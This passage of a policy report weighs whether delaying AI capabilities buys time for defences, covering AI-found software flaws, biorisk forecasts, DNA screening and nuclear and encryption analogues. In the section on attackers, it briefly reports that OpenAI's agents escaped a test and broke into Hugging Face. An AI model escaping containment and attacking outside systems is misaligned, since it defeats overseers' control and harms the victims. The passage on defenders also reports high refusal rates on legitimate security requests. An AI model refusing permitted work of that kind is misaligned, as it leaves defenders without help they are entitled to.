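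These disclosures are partly a result of the head start. Defenders with strong models found old flaws before attackers are known to have used them, as Anthropic and OpenAI had hoped. But defenders must eventually publish a patch, and each patch exposes everyone who hasn't installed it. The head start replaced a long period in which a flaw was hidden with a short one in which it was public. Organisations that can patch in a day are better off as a result, but slower ones are worse off.

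Sam Altman of OpenAI said he no longer thinks people will be able to fix all the bugs, and Anthropic's Jason Clinton warned that there won't be enough time to patch critical infrastructure, according to UNN's *Cybersecurity experts sound the alarm over a new era of AI-powered hacking* (2026). Both companies sell AI for security work, so they have a commercial interest in raising the alarm. Experts who spoke to Reuters agreed that defenders now have less time but disagreed about whether a wave of successful attacks will follow. The Straits Times' *AI-discovered bugs may soon trigger fresh disruptions, cyber experts say* quotes Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, who thinks AI tends to find exotic bugs that criminals would struggle to use.

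VulnCheck's counts fit Stenberg's view so far. It has traced 442 catalogued flaws to Anthropic's work and knows of only two that attackers have exploited. The low number could mean that the patches came in time or that the flaws were of little use to attackers. Comparing them with similar flaws in software that nobody scanned would help show which.

### What attackers used

Attackers used AI in 2026, but there is much less public evidence about which models they used. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter cites a Reuters report from October 19 that a criminal had used AI agents to break into more than 100 companies. Two days later, Microsoft described a hacker who had used an AI tool called ARTEX against hundreds of organisations. The newsletter doesn't identify the model behind either campaign. It also mentions unconfirmed speculation that AI played a part in an attack on refrigeration systems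 in French supermarkets.

Without that information, it's hard to say what the restrictions prevented. If the attackers used ordinary open-weight models, withholding Mythos Preview kept a more capable model from them, but attacks grew anyway. If they got past the safeguards on a commercial service, there was no lag for them. Only one large attack in 2026 certainly involved a restricted model, and it had no human attacker. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. Withholding a model from customers could not have prevented this.

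### Lambert's reassessment

A few weeks before Black October, Lambert had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had become an open-weight model in April. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month and little had changed. He expected any extra harm to look "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk", which this report calls smooth harm.

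On October 30, he largely stood by the argument but said he was nervous about it. He now expected a forced change in how the industry works with software, which would be expensive and difficult, and he was no longer sure "fine" was the right word for it. But he thought the word still suited people who had already expected AI to bring a hard period. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted instability without predicting collapse. He still expected people to muddle through, and noted that the trouble had so far fallen mainly on companies that run large digital products.

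Lambert's proposed test isn't a fair test of an April release. When GLM-5.3 came out, Glasswing's partners had already spent about five months using a model of similar strength to repair browsers, operating systems and networks. If little happened in September, the danger may always have been modest, or the delay may have prevented harm. An April release would have reached attackers and defenders on the same day, with none of those repairs in place.

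Black October doesn't prove him wrong either. Defenders using frontier models found the worst of its flaws, and nobody has shown that GLM-5.3 helped find them. The month does show that serious trouble can arrive in a cluster even while AI improves steadily, because one flaw in shared software exposes millions of sites at once. A few more such months, with information about which models attackers used, would be better evidence of how harm grows as AI improves than anything that happened in 2026.

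### Defenders outside the programmes

Glasswing had about 200 members by the summer, but Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Non-members had to defend themselves with weaker models. O'Shei (2026) argues in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that large companies can afford to qualify for vetted access but depend on open-source software whose maintainers have no security budget. Those maintainers then receive the reports that other people's AI models generate.

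Even approved defenders sometimes got little help. OpenAI tested how often its models would complete advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% for Daybreak Blue customers, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% in Daybreak Red. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had faced high refusal rates from all the leading companies' models. Some researchers complained that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the refusals removed.

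Defenders also turned to open-weight models as the alternative to restricted ones. Hugging Face relied on them during the July attack, which Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* describes. An organisation can't wait for a company to approve its application during a break-in, and it may not want to send sensitive records to an outside service. A rule that delayed open-weight models to slow attackers would also have taken this option away from defenders.

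The case for vetted access is that the alternatives in April were worse. Anthropic had no safeguards strong enough to stop misuse of Mythos Preview, so a general release would have given attackers the model before anybody had patched anything. The independent developer Simon Willison accepted this reasoning on the day of the launch and agreed that the software industry needed time to prepare (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026). A small group of defenders can also protect much of the public, because a browser maker or operating-system developer can protect hundreds of millions of people who never use the model.

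Both companies have since widened access. Anthropic's lowest tier now includes Mythos 5.1 and is open to maintainers, six months after the first partners got a model of that class. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for essential services. These measures address part of O'Shei's complaint, but a small project still needs someone with time to apply for access and use the model.

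Lack of access to a model wasn't the main obstacle for many of the defenders left out. The volunteer maintainers who asked Anthropic to slow down already had more confirmed flaws than they could repair, and a model better at finding flaws would have added to the backlog. They needed help writing, testing and distributing patches. An earlier general release would have let attackers start sooner without speeding up those patches. Restriction did lengthen the defence time for people who were ready to act but had no adequate tool, such as security researchers whose requests the models refused.

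## Expert forecasts of biological risk and the time defences take

In biology, the value of delaying access to a dangerous AI capability depends on how much the capability would add to the yearly risk of an epidemic and how many years society needs to build defences. Both have to be estimated. No terrorist has yet caused an epidemic, so there is no comparable count to the one Anthropic could make of the software flaws its models found and the patches that followed.

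### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* describes the largest survey of experts on the risk. In the 2025 study, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 *superforecasters* (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then did the same for thirteen scenarios in which AI had gained a particular capability by early 2026.

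The median expert put the risk at 0.3% unconditionally, and at 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the written test of laboratory troubleshooting. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

The experts considered safeguards in a different scenario, in which AI let half of non-experts make influenza virus. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.25%, falling to 0.4% with two safeguards in place. Under the first, developers of frontier models would keep their weights private and stop users from getting around the models' refusals. Under the second, major economies would make DNA suppliers screen customers and orders. The 0.4% is not comparable with the 1.5%, which comes from another scenario.

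Together, the safeguards remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added, or about nine-tenths. But keeping weights private only delays outsiders' access. If an open-weight developer matched the restricted models six months later, that protection would end and only screening would remain.

Most of the forecasters thought AI would reach the virology score after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the top team by April 2025. Taken literally, the study's forecasts then imply a 1.5% risk for 2028. Yet when the institute later surveyed 77 forecasters, the median was 0.3% again, even though the new question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage. The first group may have taken a high score by early 2026 as a sign that AI was advancing faster than they expected in every respect. The second group could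 already see such scores and may have given them less weight.

The second survey accompanied Active Site's laboratory trial. The median forecaster expected 27% of the novices with AI to complete the core tasks, but 5.2% did. After learning the result, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell to 0.2%.

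The forecasters also estimated the yearly risk given different results in a future trial. Their median estimate was 0.3% if 5% of novices with AI succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if half did. Each extra percentage point of success adds roughly 0.02 points of yearly risk throughout this range. These forecasters think risk rises smoothly with the number of capable novices, so it would jump only if that number jumped. They didn't expect such a jump, and their median predictions for success in repeat trials were 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. At the same rate, that increase would add only about 0.1 points to the yearly risk.

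### From test results to deaths

Another way to estimate the risk is to break an attack into parts. Luca Righetti of GovAI did this for epidemics caused by individuals or very small groups. His model divides people into biologists with PhDs, science graduates and everyone else. For each group, it multiplies the number of people by the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share who would complete the rest of the operation without being stopped, and the share who would try in a given year. It then multiplies the result by the chance that a release becomes an epidemic and by the number of deaths the epidemic would cause.

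Righetti's central estimate is that about 89,000 people could do this today and that the yearly risk of an epidemic is 0.15%. He then supposes that AI raises the share of science graduates who can make a virus from 1% to 11% and also helps with planning. About 981,000 people could then do it, and the yearly risk would rise to 1.05%. The number of capable people would grow elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold, because most of those added belong to groups that are less likely to try.

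AI would also change who poses most of the risk. By a rough calculation from Righetti's central figures, biologists with PhDs account for about 70% of the risk today, and science graduates would account for about 60% of it in the AI scenario. He assumes that people without PhDs would be twice as willing to try once they knew AI could help them, which a trial of novices can't test because it measures skill. If their willingness stayed the same, the risk would be about 0.7% instead of 1.05%.

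The AI scenario raises expected deaths from 2,000 a year to 14,000. The increase is equivalent to about $100 billion a year at the value the US government puts on a life in cost-benefit analysis. If AI could also help discover more dangerous viruses, expected deaths would reach 52,000 a year. The yearly risk would be only slightly higher, at 1.3%, but each epidemic would kill four times as many people. This gives some support to Anthropic's separate threshold for new weapons.

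Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median estimates were 0.1% a year without the capability and 0.6% with it. They had read Righetti's reasoning first, so their agreement is weaker support than independent estimates would be.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes a more general version of this approach. Experts estimate each part of a risk model for several levels of AI capability, and anyone can then use a new model's test results to look up its estimated risk. A table of these estimates would show whether experts expect risk to rise steadily or jump between two levels, but it would still be based on their judgements rather than observed attacks.

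### The price of a year's delay

These estimates give a rough value for delay. Suppose a capability raises the yearly risk of an epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%, or by 1.2 percentage points. Each month that outsiders go without it then removes 0.1 points of risk. A three-month lag removes about 0.3 points and a two-year lag about 2.4, without counting any defences built in that time.

The same calculation for the other estimates gives these results, all in percentage points:

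| Estimate | Added risk per year | Removed by a three-month lag | Removed by a two-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, AI matches top virologists | 1.2 | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| Experts, half of non-experts can make influenza | 0.95 | 0.24 | 1.9 |
| The same scenario with both safeguards | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| Righetti | 0.9 | 0.23 | 1.8 |
| Righetti's reviewers | 0.5 | 0.13 | 1.0 |
| Later survey, 25% of novices succeed | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

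Righetti counts only epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people and are caused by individuals or very small groups, while the surveys cover every human cause but use a higher death threshold.

An added risk of 1.2 percentage points a year means one extra epidemic every 83 years on average. This is a very low attack rate in the earlier model of a single catastrophe, so each month of lag is worth about the same. A three-month lag in biology is therefore worth about an eighth of a two-year lag, even if biology has a sharp threshold.

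Righetti's estimate implies that each month of lag prevents about 1,000 expected deaths, worth roughly $9 billion. His reviewers' medians imply about half as many deaths. These are averages over possible futures, most of which have no epidemic with or without the lag, so a government that delayed access by a year would probably never find out whether it had prevented any deaths.

The safeguards change the value of a lag more than anything else in the table. Once both are working, a year of lag is worth a tenth of a point instead of almost a full point.

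### How fragile the numbers are

Individual forecasts varied widely around the medians. In the later survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk of an outbreak in 2028 at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, which is 200 times as high. Righetti's own 90% range for his AI scenario is 0.15% to 13% a year, and his range for the value of the added harm is $10 billion to $1 trillion.

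Where their forecasts could be checked, forecasters have made large errors in both directions, underestimating AI on the written test and overestimating it in the laboratory. Virologists predicted the trial's results least accurately. Their median forecast was that 30% of novices would succeed without AI, compared with the superforecasters' 8%, and 6.6% did. The groups were small, but expertise in virology doesn't seem to be enough to predict what beginners can do.

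Deaths are even harder to forecast than attacks. The reviewers' ranges spanned about one order of magnitude for the number of capable people, two for the chance of an epidemic and three for deaths. Much depends on very rare, very large epidemics. Most of the historical estimates that Righetti used imply an average of 1 to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic, but leaving out those that kill more than 100 million people lowers the average to between 0.4 and 1.1 million. Forecasters also disagree more about the worst outcomes. In an earlier tournament, superforecasters generally gave lower probabilities of biological catastrophe than experts did, as Williams reported in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

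The later survey's definition of a human-caused outbreak includes laboratory accidents. Keeping AI from outsiders would do little to prevent a leak from a professional laboratory, and it can't remove the risk from people who already have the skills, so some of the baseline risk would remain.

Some researchers doubt that the evidence supports any number. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the available research and found it immature, often speculative and its methods not always openly reported. Active Site's later trial didn't resolve this doubt. The forecasts are still useful for comparing policies, because the ratio between a three-month and a two-year lag doesn't depend on the exact risk, but they are a poor basis for claiming that a particular control will save a specific number of lives.

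The value of delay also depends on whether the danger ever passes. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) converted earlier forecasts into yearly risks of far larger pandemics. Both experts and superforecasters expected the risk from engineered pathogens to be higher in 2030–2050 than before 2030, then to decline in the long run after 2050. If defences cause that decline and arrive at the same time regardless of the delay, delaying outsiders' access during the dangerous decades prevents harm permanently, whereas if the danger never ends, delay mostly postpones the harm.

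### Esvelt's case for delay

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT and co-founder of SecureBio, argues that delay is essential because good defences are possible in principle but will take years to build. *Delay, Detect, Defend* (Esvelt, 2022) is about biotechnology in general, not AI models. It argues that society can't yet stop a deliberately released pandemic virus and can't deter people who want mass death for its own sake. Until society can contain such a virus, Esvelt reasons, its only option is to keep the necessary knowledge and materials away from such people.

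He estimated that perhaps 30,000 people with doctorates already had the skills to make some viruses. They lacked a virus that anyone had credibly identified as able to start a new pandemic. He therefore wanted governments to stop research that aims to identify such viruses, journals to refuse papers that could enable a catastrophe, and DNA suppliers to screen every order.

According to Esvelt, a typical advance from a leading laboratory took one year to reach other laboratories, five years to reach undergraduates and other people with moderate skills, and 12 or 13 years to reach high-school students. The lag of about five years between experts and moderately skilled people is roughly ten times the lag of open-weight models in hacking. If AI coaching cut those five years to two, defenders would lose three years even if nobody made a new discovery. A control on AI models would recover only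 part of that time.

Esvelt wants the delay to end once two kinds of defence are ready. The first would detect any spreading pathogen early, including one nobody had seen before. The second would mainly prevent infection, because he doesn't think medicines can be relied on to arrive in time or to work against every pathogen. For this he proposes protective equipment for essential workers and lights that disinfect the air in buildings.

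### Seventeen years of DNA screening

DNA screening has the best-documented timetable of all these defences. A supplier compares each order with databases of dangerous sequences and checks that the customer is legitimate. The US government first published guidance on this in 2010, as a voluntary best practice, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). In April 2024, the White House issued a framework that required federally funded life-science researchers to buy from suppliers who screen, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes.

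President Trump rescinded the order behind that framework in January 2025. In May he ordered the White House science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. More than 400 days later, a senator wrote to ask whether there was a new version (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026). The government published the replacement on November 5, 2026, eighteen months after the May order, and will phase it in over 340 days. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays reporting from the journal *Science* that federally funded researchers will then have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesis machines from approved suppliers.

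If the schedule holds, the rule will take full effect in October 2027, 17 years after the first guidance and 29 months after the presidential order. Major suppliers were already screening voluntarily, so most of that time went into deciding whether and how to require screening.

Suppose a capability that adds 0.95 points of yearly risk appeared at the frontier in May 2025, and protection arrives in October 2027. With no lag, the added risk over those 29 months is about 2.3 points. A six-month lag reduces it to 1.8 points, and a two-year lag to 0.4. This overstates the protection from the new rule, which covers only some buyers.

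Screening also needs maintenance. In October 2025, researchers showed in computer tests that some protein sequences redesigned by AI could get past suppliers' screening software. The Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports that screening companies distributed fixes before the study appeared. They could do so because the researchers told them first, giving them a small defender-first window. The defence time for screening therefore starts again, on a smaller scale, whenever AI gets better at designing sequences.

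### Detection, vaccines, equipment and clean air

Esvelt's detection system would read all the genetic material in airport wastewater and look for sequences that are increasing exponentially. In 2022, he estimated that covering all 328 US ports of entry would cost less than $1 billion a year, and that a basic global network might cost tens of millions. SecureBio has since published research on indoor air sampling and on how to choose samples for early detection, so parts of the method were still under study in 2024 and 2025.

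Early warning matters because infections multiply. If cases double every five days, one sixty-fourth as many people are infected when a warning comes 30 days sooner. But a warning protects people only if they have a way to respond, and vaccines would probably not be ready.

The United States and the other G7 countries aim to have a vaccine within 100 days of sequencing a new virus. Esvelt thinks that is too slow. In the 100 days after scientists in South Africa sequenced the omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus, it infected a quarter of the United States and as much as half of Europe. He expects a deliberate release to spread faster. Designing a vaccine can take a day, but testing, manufacturing and distributing it take much longer.

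The 100 days are a response time, counted from the start of an outbreak. The defence time D is separate and includes the years needed to build factories and prepare trials. A lag on AI models gives governments more time for that preparation, but it doesn't speed up the response once someone has released a virus.

Protective equipment avoids this problem because workers can have it before an outbreak. Esvelt wants comfortable, powered respirators for everyone who keeps food, water, energy, policing, healthcare and critical manufacturing running, about 10% of the US population. In 2022, nobody had developed equipment that met his standard, though he thought it needed no fundamental advance. If factories could make a million sets a month, supplying about 34 million people would take almost three years once a design was ready. A six-month lag would then be long enough to make less than a fifth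 of the sets, and a two-year lag about 70%. A partial stockpile is still useful because each set protects a worker.

Air disinfection would work without anyone changing their behaviour. Ultraviolet light at wavelengths of 200 to 230 nanometres kills viruses and bacteria but appears not to penetrate the outer layers of skin and eyes. When Esvelt wrote, the international body that sets exposure limits had declined to raise them until researchers completed several new safety studies. He proposed installing lamps at many sites, switching on a random half and testing the occupants for infections over a year. Lamps then cost $10,000 to $20,000 a year for every 100 square metres, and the LEDs that could replace them needed to become at least fifty times more efficient.

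The table compares the defences with two possible lags. The figures for screening follow from the US timetable. The other entries are rough judgements based on the steps that Esvelt described in 2022, and progress since then may have shortened some of the times.

| Defence | Time or remaining steps | Six-month lag | Two-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | 29 months from US order to full effect | Covers a fifth | Covers four-fifths |
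| Early detection | Choose sampling methods, fund and equip sites | Pilot sites | A basic network |
| Protective equipment | Develop a design, then make tens of millions of sets | Design work | A partial stockpile |
| Air disinfection | Safety studies, year-long trials, cheaper lamps | Half a trial | Trials and first installations |
| Vaccines in 100 days | Build factories and plan trials in advance | Little change | Some extra capacity |

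Open-weight models currently lag by about six months in hacking, which is not enough time to finish any of these defences. Two years would be enough to do much of the work on several of them, but only if governments started at once. They often don't, as the missed 90-day deadline shows. A longer lag could even encourage them to wait, if it makes the problem seem less urgent.

### Controlling materials when models can't be controlled

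Since controls on models wear off, some people think controls on physical materials should be the main defence. A digital design can't infect anyone until somebody makes the pathogen, which takes DNA, equipment and laboratory supplies. Screening orders for these materials works the same way whether an attacker used a restricted model, an open-weight one or a textbook, and it puts almost no burden on AI developers and their users. This fits Sytsma's advice to guard the other things an attacker needs.

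Mandatory screening has unusually broad support. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined biosecurity experts from the political left and right in an open letter calling for it, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. The National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) summarises a Senate bill from January that would require all gene-synthesis providers to screen orders and customers.

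The new US policy falls well short of that. It applies only to federally funded buyers, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* says Congress would have to close the gap. Esvelt welcomed the policy but found some of its key terms vague. He hopes it will lead suppliers to screen all their customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that it doesn't cover machines already in laboratories or routes to a dangerous pathogen that don't start with synthetic DNA. The government has also assigned enforcement to its standards agency, NIST, without securing enough money for it.

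Foreign suppliers are another gap in screening. About 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China, so ChinaTalk recommends putting screening on the agenda of the US-China AI talks. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to follow them. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own measures.

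In 2022, Esvelt estimated that members of the industry group that screens orders supplied about 80% of the market. Because an attacker needs only one careless supplier, screening 80% of orders could stop far fewer than 80% of determined attackers. Much of the protection may therefore come only when the last few suppliers adopt screening.

Esvelt thinks universal screening could reduce unauthorised access more than a hundredfold, but mainly by stopping individuals who depend on commercial suppliers. Well-resourced groups could still get what they needed. If individuals account for 90% of the risk, cutting their share a hundredfold would leave about 11% of the total, but if they account for only half, it would leave just over 50%. Righetti's model covers only individuals and very small groups, while Montague expects the most serious threat to come from large programmes, so they would disagree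 about how much screening can achieve.

Physical bottlenecks may also weaken as AI improves. The Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, where it tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures and cut the cost of making a standard protein by 40%. People still had to keep the laboratory running, and the work did not involve pathogens. But if automated laboratories take over more of the skilled work, their operators will need to vet customers as carefully as DNA suppliers do.

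Gronvall considers screening necessary but only one of many tools, and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. Unlike delaying access to AI models, these measures would also help against natural pandemics, so the spending would be worthwhile even if the forecasts of AI-enabled attacks turned out to be far too high.

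## Earlier attempts to buy time against nuclear weapons and encryption

Governments spent much of the last century trying to stop others from getting nuclear weapons and, later, strong encryption. Several of those attempts ended long ago, so historians can ask how much time they gained and how it was used. Nuclear weapons have a sharp threshold, because a state with nine-tenths of the material it needs still cannot build a bomb. The strength of encryption instead increases gradually, with each increase in key length making a message harder to read.

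### Centrifuges

The hardest step in building a nuclear weapon is producing the *fissile material*, either plutonium or *enriched* uranium. In the 1940s, the American gaseous-diffusion enrichment plant at Oak Ridge had 12,000 workers at its wartime peak, and by 1945 it used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a few dozen people could enrich uranium with *gas centrifuges*, fast-spinning machines that fit in a school cafeteria, according to the nuclear scientist R. Scott Kemp, quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025).

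In 1954, Brazil tried to buy centrifuges from a West German firm, but the US occupation authorities refused to allow the sale, according to the National Security Archive. Brazil started its own programme in 1979. The refusal probably explains little of the 25-year gap, because the German machines had marginal capacity.

In 1960, the United States asked every Western research programme to classify its centrifuge designs, and all agreed. But the US government had already published most of the necessary information, in reports by an engineer who had worked on the Soviet centrifuge as a prisoner of war. Within a decade, nine countries had successful programmes. Kemp tells this history in a chapter of *Moving Beyond Pretense*, edited by Sokolski (2014).

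*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) argues that nearly any state can now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or materials that export rules can control. Of the about 20 national programmes Kemp studied, 14 had independently developed a centrifuge suitable for weapons work. The chapter in Sokolski's volume puts the average time from the start of a programme to a design ready for mass production at 25 months, give or take 11. The early American and British teams took about 15 months with no more than 15 technical staff. Australia was the slowest, at almost six years, but its team never had more than six people.

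By these figures, a state that can't import centrifuges is delayed by about two years. Kemp told MIT News, in *3 Questions*, that technology had once been a real barrier but that the barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s.

The average covers only the time taken to develop the machine, and a state still has to build a plant and then a weapon. It also leaves out any programme that never produced a usable design. Many of the countries Kemp studied, such as Britain, Japan and Sweden, had strong engineering industries, so their speed may not be a good guide to how quickly poorer states could develop the machine.

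Those who think supply controls worked point to the countries that caused the most alarm. The presentation *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* argues that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea couldn't make centrifuges themselves and concentrated on buying what they needed abroad, often illegally. By 2003, Iran's programme had been running in secret for more than 15 years, according to *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008). Sanctions continued to hurt the programme after that. The Institute for Science and International Security (2011) reported that Iran was short of a key material and thought it unlikely ever to build tens of thousands of its standard centrifuges.

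Kemp explains the slow progress differently. Several of these countries bought designs from A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had stolen them from a Dutch contractor. The designs were incomplete, and the centrifuge they described was much harder to make than the basic Soviet type. Kemp thinks Pakistan would probably have moved faster without them.

If he is right, Iran took about 13 years longer than Kemp's average mostly because of a bad purchase. The controls may still have helped, because they pushed buyers towards a black market that intelligence agencies were watching. In Kemp's account, this exposed programmes that might otherwise have stayed hidden. The Soviet Union ran centrifuge plants for 34 years before the United States learned of them from the Russians. A control can therefore appear to work only because nobody has found the programmes it failed to stop.

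Sanctions may have achieved more than export rules. Miller finds in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that since the late 1970s they have failed to halt nuclear programmes already under way but have deterred other states from starting them. This success is hard to see because the deterred states have no programmes to point to. Visible cases such as Iran and Pakistan are the ones that sanctions were least likely to influence.

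Kemp doesn't want to abolish controls. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that he considers them useful against more advanced centrifuges and other routes to a bomb. He also accepts that they can add to the difficulties of a badly organised programme, as in Libya and perhaps Iraq.

Whether anyone used the delay depended mostly on politics. Taiwan and South Korea gave up their weapons programmes under pressure from the United States, which they relied on for protection, and Libya gave up its programme in exchange for sanctions relief and better relations. Pakistan had its procurement disrupted too, but its rivalry with India continued and it built the bomb.

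### The attack on Osirak

In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nuclear reactor in Iraq. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which draws on newer Iraqi sources, finds that the attack forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route but also led it to start a secret nuclear weapons programme. The programme was grossly inefficient, yet ten years later Iraq was on the threshold of being able to make nuclear weapons. Many people nonetheless remember the attack as the end of Saddam Hussein's nuclear ambitions.

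The delay depends on what Iraq would have done with the reactor. The political scientist Dan Reiter concluded in 2005 that Osirak was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons. Even if Iraq had tried and escaped detection, it might not have made enough for one bomb until well into the 1990s, according to Hot Air's *The Osirak attack backfired and so will an attack on Iran* (2012). The French technicians and international inspectors at the site would also have made secrecy difficult.

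If Reiter is right, the attack did little to delay an Iraqi bomb and may even have brought it closer. The attack looks better if Saddam would eventually have started a weapons programme anyway, because then the slower route was a real delay. In either case, Israel and its allies could not use the 1980s to stop the new effort because they didn't know about its centrifuges, which inspectors learned of only after the 1991 Gulf War.

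A strike on a nuclear programme can destroy years of work and still lead the state to build a weapon sooner. Suppose a state is three years into a ten-year project when an attack destroys all its work. If it starts again at the same pace, it finishes in year 13. If its leaders respond by doubling the pace, it finishes in year 8, two years earlier than it would have without the attack.

Syria's nuclear programme, by contrast, never recovered after Israel bombed its Al-Kibar reactor in 2007. According to Kemp, this was because Syria had relied on North Korea for the reactor and couldn't build another by itself. A setback lasts longer when those affected lack the skills to repair the damage.

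*Nuclear (De)Proliferation* (Petrovics, 2018) looked for the same effect across many countries, using yearly data from 1945 to 2012. It found that the most common coercive tactics were more likely to encourage a weapons programme than to reverse one, because they made governments feel less secure. This seems to conflict with Miller's result, but both could hold if threats work on governments that have not yet committed to a weapons programme and backfire on those that have. CSIS similarly objects that chip export controls push others to develop competing technology.

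The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that attacks can drive a nuclear programme underground while giving the attacker a false sense of security.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a piece of malware, mainly developed by the United States and Israel, that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant while the operators' screens showed normal readings. In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges there, more than the usual rate of breakage would explain, as Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) noted in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*

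International inspectors' centrifuge counts allow a rough estimate of the delay. According to Fox News (2014), Iran was operating 4,920 centrifuges in May 2009, 3,772 in September 2010 and 4,816 that November. If the number fell and recovered steadily between those dates, and all the centrifuges were equally productive, Iran lost about two months of output at the May 2009 level. The true loss could be higher, because Iran had planned to expand the plant, or lower, because these centrifuges often broke down on their own.

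Most published judgements of Stuxnet are consistent with a short delay to Iran's nuclear programme. The Institute for Science and International Security, quoted in Dawn, reported that Stuxnet delayed the centrifuge programme in 2010 but not the build-up of low-enriched uranium. Jon Lindsay of the University of Toronto concluded that it produced at best "a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate itself". The Cato Institute, which quotes him, notes that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013.

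In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, Barzashka (2013) finds the evidence that Stuxnet had any impact circumstantial, and thinks that it may, in hindsight, have benefited Iran overall. One reason, according to Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013), is that Stuxnet revealed weaknesses that Iran could then repair. The article adds that intelligence agencies maintain that Stuxnet did slow production.

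Her other criticism is that the attack came too early. In 2009 and 2010, Iran was not close to making a weapon. Firstpost's *Stuxnet virus strengthened Iranian nuclear programme* quotes her argument that a cyberattack could have gained valuable time if Iran had already begun producing weapons-grade material. Two months might then have been enough for other governments to respond. But the delay came years before that point, so it gave them almost nothing they didn't already have, and Iran had time to make up the loss.

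Diplomats eventually used the overall delay to Iran's nuclear programme, though sanctions and unreliable centrifuges probably contributed more to it than Stuxnet did. In November 2013, Iran agreed to freeze parts of the programme while negotiations continued. But Stuxnet also seems to have pushed Iran towards cyber weapons. Aanonsen (2025), in *The technopolitics of cybersecurity*, cites claims that Iran's security services made developing their own a priority after the attack.

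### Export rules for encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996, the US government regulated the export of most encryption software as a weapon, largely because its intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign communications. Exporters could get quick approval for mass-market software only if its keys were short, usually 40 bits. Each additional bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try, so there are about 65,000 times as many 56-bit keys as 40-bit keys.

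People determined to have strong encryption hardly had to wait. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a strong encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon appeared on computers abroad. The government investigated him for three years, then dropped the case. Volunteers later exported a newer version legally by printing its source code in books, which the export rules didn't cover, and scanning the pages in Europe. Foreign companies also sold their own strong encryption products.

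The rules had much more effect on people who used the encryption that came with their software. Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the mid-1990s, produced a version with strong encryption for Americans and a 40-bit version for everyone else. Most foreign users had to wait roughly five years for the strong version, from the arrival of secure browsers in about 1995 until the government lifted most of the limits in January 2000. Some could avoid the wait by using an Australian programmer's free patch, which restored the browser's full strength.

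In Commey's terms, the encryption rules delayed opportunists for years and sophisticated adversaries for almost no time. Partial access was still useful to the intelligence agencies. Each year that most foreign traffic stayed weakly protected gave them more to read, even though their most careful targets had escaped surveillance. How much they gained is secret, so outsiders can't weigh it against the rules' drawbacks.

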